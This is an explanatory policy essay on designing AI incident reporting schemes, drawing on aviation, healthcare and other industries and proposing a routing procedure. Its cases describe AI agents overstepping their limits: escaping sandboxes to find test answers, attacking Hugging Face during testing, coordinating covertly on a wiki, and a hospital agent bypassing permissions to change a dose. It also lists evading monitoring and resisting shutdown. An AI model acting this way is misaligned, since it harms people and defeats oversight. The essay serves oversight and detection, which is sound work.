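Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Several of these industries run parallel reporting systems. The US nuclear regulator, for example, has a safety hotline for the public as well as mandatory reporting by companies.

Near misses and actual injuries often go to the same system, but most systems don't accept both safety incidents and violations of people's rights. So there is more precedent for combining the sandbox escape with a patient's injury than with Noon's refusal. This precedent may be weaker for AI. Wei and Heim suggest that the two kinds of system developed separately partly because people, rather than machines, used to cause most rights violations.

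Opening a system to more groups brings in new information. In a study of one emergency department, staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers identified others. The US database of aircraft collisions with wildlife also draws on several sources, and researchers estimated that 91% of collisions were being reported.

Pesticide reporting involves farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several levels of government. Local offices handle most cases and pass on useful information. According to Wei and Heim, national and international systems tend to focus on events that are severe or that predict greater risks. An AI scheme could work the same way, with hospitals and benefits offices resolving individual cases and reporting patterns or possible precursors to a national team.

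These comparisons can help identify workable arrangements, but they can't show which design detects more. Wei and Heim did not carry out a full cost-benefit analysis, and no industry in their review ran the three designs side by side.

### Aviation's two routes

American aviation separates confidential reports of mistakes from the investigation of accidents. Suppose a tired pilot misunderstands an instruction and steers towards a runway in use, but stops in time. The pilot can describe this to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which also takes reports from air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. The space agency NASA runs the system for the aviation regulator, the FAA, because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names when it processes the reports, and the FAA can't use them to punish anyone, with some exceptions.

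If the aircraft had hit another, the airline would have had to report the collision, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could have investigated. Its investigators use flight recorders and work with outside experts and the companies involved. The board can't force anyone to follow its recommendations. Wei and Heim think companies are more willing to cooperate because of this independence and because they can see what the investigators learn.

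ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, including information that other sources didn't provide. Pilot reports and crash investigations suit different kinds of evidence. A pilot who made a mistake may be the only person who knows why, so the FAA needs the pilot's trust. After a crash there is wreckage and recorded data, and the public expects an explanation.

Copying the arrangement doesn't guarantee the same success. NASA also runs a confidential system for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. So an independent operator isn't enough if companies see no benefit in taking part.

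Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would readily take part either, because they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. Removing names would also do less to conceal who filed a report, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and a detailed account of a model's behaviour could easily identify which one.

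Confidential reporting could still protect the engineer who files the report, even if readers guess the employer. This could have helped the OpenAI employees who said they were pressured to keep quiet about the wiki. Some evidence also suggests that protection encourages reports. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

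*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, endorses Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate AI incident reporting from legal liability, as aviation does, and set up independent investigators. Under the EU's present rules, providers of high-risk systems must instead report to the authority that can penalise them.

### The case for sharing

People often can't tell what kind of event they have seen. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know that they could report flaws to OpenAI and Anthropic, or which of the companies' forms to use. Reporting forms ranged from seven fields for one of OpenAI's to 53 for one from MITRE, a US research nonprofit. A patient's daughter is unlikely to know better than these researchers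 where to report.

Supporters of separate channels could reply that a good website would direct people to the right office. That would help someone who has received a refusal letter, but it would not have helped the wiki's moderator, who saw thousands of strange posts and had no reason to look for an office that handles runaway AI agents.

Dixon and Frase (2024), of CSET at Georgetown University, propose in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* a scheme that combines mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people and organisations in the industry, and reports from the public. They argue that each kind misses incidents when used alone. Voluntary reporting in healthcare produced few reports, while a mandatory scheme can't cover events its designers failed to anticipate.

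They also give an example from driving. The US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021. After it made reporting mandatory, it recorded 522 crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance in less than two years. This comparison exaggerates the effect of mandatory reporting, because an investigation is much more work than a report and the number of equipped cars was growing. But the legal duty very likely made some difference.

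A shared form also makes reports comparable. US states adopted a national list of serious medical events in different ways, and Dixon and Frase found that this made it hard to combine the states' data and spot national trends. A team investigating errors in benefits software would have the same difficulty if every state described them differently.

Another argument is that everyday failures and catastrophic precursors may have common causes, as seems likely for reward hacking. This is a good reason to let analysts compare both kinds of report, but they can do that without putting the reports in one queue. The argument also has little relevance to cases like Noon's.

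### The case for separation

The most common objection to pooling is that minor reports will swamp the important ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields' schemes have sometimes risked "drowning signal in noise". Wei and Heim warn similarly about reports that are really product complaints.

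The calculation above supports this objection to a single queue, where most precursors went uninvestigated once staff ran out of time. The objection is weaker against a shared intake, because ten thousand complaints about chatbots won't delay a developer's report if the office sends it directly to specialists.

The two kinds of report also call for different expertise and different deadlines. Noon needed someone who understood Medicaid and could get the decision reversed before she ran short of money for prescriptions. The engineer needs someone who can read an agent's logs within hours, because the same model may be running elsewhere. One team could employ both kinds of expert, but it couldn't sensibly rank both cases on one scale.

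*The California Report* recommends passing reports to agencies that already have authority and expertise in the relevant field. A medical regulator, for example, could investigate a faulty diagnosis without waiting for a new AI law. This supports separate handling, but someone still has to receive each report and decide which agency should get it.

Victims often have reason to want publicity, while security teams often have reason to avoid it. After Noon's case appeared in the news, other applicants could recognise the same problem in their own refusals. A public account of how an agent left its sandbox could help people make other agents do the same. A single confidentiality rule for everything may therefore hide ordinary harms or expose dangerous details. For example, CalMatters notes that California officials may redact what companies describe as trade secrets. That would be a poor rule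 for complaints about public benefits.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. They designed their system, FLARE-AI, to keep no copy of a report by default. A government office has to keep records, but it can store the technical details of an escape separately from the rest of the file.

Separate channels may also make companies more candid. Wei and Heim suggest creating different systems for learning and accountability. A recent case in California shows the tension between the two. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball reports that the state's attorney general demanded more information from OpenAI in October 2026 while the company was disclosing further incidents with its agents. The investigation had begun in September, after the attack on Hugging Face, so the new disclosures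 did not start it, but another developer could easily conclude that disclosing less is safer.

But accountability also prevents harm. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having to report breaches. A scheme whose operators promised never to act on what they learned would lose this effect. It would be better to keep the confidential reports from enforcement staff but let those staff pursue the same event with evidence from elsewhere.

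### A narrow duty with an open entrance

The CSET proposal and *The California Report* both combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. Dixon and Frase want broad coverage across sectors, with a central authority setting minimum requirements that each agency could adapt to its own field. An independent body would investigate major incidents, and AI systems would record data automatically, as aircraft do. *The California Report* would require reports from developers and invite them from users. Its criteria would start narrow and widen as officials learned from the results.

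These proposals are compatible if the narrow criteria apply only to the legal duty to report. Developers would have to report a short list of events, and anyone could voluntarily report anything else. Companies would know what the law required, and the office would still hear about events that aren't on the list.

Two details of the California proposal would work badly for precursors. An initial list of only harms would leave out every escape that hurt nobody, so the list should also include actions. *The California Report* also suggests that developers could earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing a product well before release and publishing a summary. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so testing can produce the events that most need reporting.

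California's portal is already part of a shared intake, but the state still lacks a duty to read the public's reports and a team to handle individual harms.

### A routing procedure

FLARE-AI shows that one form can serve many recipients. It accepts every kind of flaw and incident, and it starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions appear next. Six fields are required, and a filer can complete up to 30. The filer can then send the report to dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once.

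FLARE-AI's designers describe it as a tool for coordination rather than legal compliance, and they have not yet measured whether it increases reporting. An official scheme could use the same approach and add separate teams with a duty to act, for example through the following procedure.

1. **Take a short report.** The filer describes the event in plain words and gives the date, the product and any harm. The filer also answers whether the system did something it was not supposed to be able to do, and whether anyone is still in danger. "Don't know" is an acceptable answer to every question. Developers add the model version, the safeguard that failed and the other places where the model is running.
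2. **Deal with immediate problems.** If someone is in danger, staff contact the emergency services. If the report concerns child sexual abuse material, the form tells the filer where to report it and warns against attaching it, because possessing such material can be a crime.
3. **Check the designated-event list.** One match sends the report to precursor specialists the same day, even if nobody was hurt and no similar report exists. Europe's drug regulator treats reports of certain grave reactions in much the same way.
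4. **Open a file for each need.** A caseworker handles harm to a person and a specialist handles a possible precursor. Mixed cases go to both, under one reference number, and neither team can close the other's file. The caseworker sees the medical records, while the specialist sees the technical details of the failure.
5. **Compare the files every week.** Analysts from both teams look for reports that involve the same model, tool or unusual behaviour.

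The initial list could contain these events:

- an agent gets past a restriction on what it may reach or do
- a model disables or misleads its monitoring, or keeps running after someone tries to stop it
- a person or a model copies or opens a model's weights without permission
- agents coordinate by a route that nobody gave them
- a model gives usable help with a weapon that could kill many people
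- an event that the triage officer can't explain and that could happen elsewhere

The last item is deliberately vague because the other five will become outdated. It also lets officers pass on something strange without proving it is dangerous. If one widely used agent keeps getting past the same restriction, the doubling rule for repeated events would stop the reports from overwhelming the specialists.

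Unlike California's form, this procedure has the office decide whether an event qualifies. Allowing uncertain answers also matters. When security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI with real flaws, they identified the lack of an "unknown" option as one of the problems. For dates, Sidhu and colleagues mention the simple solution of letting filers mark each one as known, estimated or unknown.

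Weekly comparison works only if analysts choose the reports carefully. In the worked example, the two readings miss about one public precursor a year. If specialists also read 100 of the other public reports at random each week, they would cover about 5% of them and find one missed precursor about every 20 years. They would do better to search for reports that resemble their open cases, or in which the filer said a system did something it shouldn't have been able to do.

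### Five sample reports

Two of these reports are invented, and the other three imagine how people in real cases might have used the procedure.

| Report | Match on the list | File | First person to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Noon says the state ignored her disability and refused her Medicaid | None | Harm | Benefits caseworker |
| An engineer says an agent left its sandbox to look up test answers | Got past a restriction | Precursor | Agent specialist |
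| A nurse says a hospital agent changed a dose without permission and made a patient ill | Got past a restriction | Both | Medical safety officer and agent specialist |
| A moderator says thousands of new accounts are posting on a quiet wiki and restoring deleted pages | Unexplained event | Precursor | Agent specialist |
| A parent says a chatbot encouraged their child's suicide | None at first | Harm, and perhaps precursor later | Caseworker trained in bereavement |

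Noon's caseworker would send her report to the state agency that can reverse the decision, then search for other complaints about the same software. If enough matched, the faulty software would become a separate case. None of this would involve the precursor specialists.

The engineer's report would reach a specialist within a day. That person would ask whether the developer had closed the gap, whether the agent had tried to hide what it did, and which other companies used a similar sandbox. The office could then warn those companies without publishing the method.

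The nurse's report is the reason for having two files. The medical safety officer would make sure the hospital treated the patient and checked other prescriptions. The specialist would find out how the agent bypassed its permissions and where else the same model had similar access. If the hospital settled with the patient, the safety officer could close their file while the specialist's stayed open.

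The wiki is the hardest test, because a tired triage officer might have mistaken the moderator's report for spam and deleted it. An officer who opened a few of the posts would have found accounts exchanging advice on leaving sandboxes, which ordinary spammers don't do. A specialist could then have asked AI companies whether the accounts belonged to them. The moderator noticed the traffic in June, so a prompt report would have given officials at least 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face. They might still have failed to prevent it, since nobody would have been obliged to pause any tests.

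Suicide isn't on the list because one death usually reveals little about whether a model could cause mass harm. The caseworker would still treat the report as urgent, help the family save the conversations and ask the company to keep its logs. If the conversations suggested that the model encouraged almost anything its user proposed, testers could check whether it also encouraged people to plan attacks. A positive result would open a precursor file.

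### Checking whether the scheme works

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assesses whether each country has an official reporting channel, legal duties to report, explicit coverage of near misses or precursors, formal ways to share reports between institutions, and published records of incidents officials have handled since 2024. A country could have all five and still miss most precursors, so the people running a scheme also need to measure how well it performs.

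They can start by planting test reports. Suppose a small team writes 40 realistic precursor reports, half in an engineer's language and half in a confused bystander's, and mixes them with the real ones. If triage officers flag 34, their measured sensitivity is 85%, and the true figure is probably between 71% and 93%. The results for each style may be more useful than the total. Officers who flag 19 of the 20 reports in the engineer's style but only 15 of the 20 in the bystander's probably need more training in reading accounts from the public.

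The team should also plant test reports of individual harms, to check that officers don't neglect such harms. Somebody has to remove every test report before an investigator contacts a company. Planted reports can't measure how well officers recognise truly new events, because test writers can only include what they have thought of.

Another useful figure is the share of confirmed precursors that the office first learned about from outsiders. A high share could mean that developers aren't looking for incidents or aren't reporting them, or that outside researchers have become better at finding them. Investigators can distinguish these explanations by asking when each developer first knew about the precursor. A share of zero isn't necessarily a good sign, because the public may not know that the office exists.

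*Time to escalation* is the time between an event and someone with the power to act learning of it. The office should record when the event happened, when anyone first noticed it, when they reported it, when a specialist read the report and when someone acted. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and a deadline counted from that discovery would not have started until then. Better monitoring might have shortened that delay, which faster triage could not have done.

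Averages can hide the worst delays. If specialists read nine reports within a day and the tenth after two months, the median is still under a day. The office should therefore also publish the slowest cases and explain them where it safely can.

None of these checks counts the precursors that nobody reported. *Capture-recapture* can estimate some of them. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked. If most are, the first catch probably included most of the fish in the lake.

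For incidents, two independent lists take the place of the two catches:

Estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both

Suppose developers report 12 precursors in a year, outsiders report 8, and 6 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 8 ÷ 6 = 16. The office has reports of 14 different precursors (12 + 8 − 6), so it has probably missed about 2.

Such small numbers make the estimate fragile. If only four precursors appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 24 and the number missed would rise from two to eight. An analyst could cause that change by failing, in two cases, to notice that a developer and an outsider had described the same event.

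The formula also assumes that appearing on one list doesn't affect an event's chance of appearing on the other. If developers mostly report events that outsiders have already published, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high when the lists overlap too little, as they would if developers saw mainly internal tests and outsiders saw mainly activity on the open web.

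The method suits individual harms better because there are more of them. If legal charities know of 60 people wrongly refused by one benefits system, the state's complaints office knows of 90, and 18 people appear on both lists, the estimated total is 300. Together the lists cover 132 people, which leaves about 168 others who may need help. The real number is probably higher, because someone determined enough to contact a charity is also more likely to complain to the state.

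The estimate leaves out precursors that neither developers' staff nor outsiders could have noticed. Auditors could find some of these by checking random samples of developers' logs, and their findings would also give the office a third list to compare with the other two.
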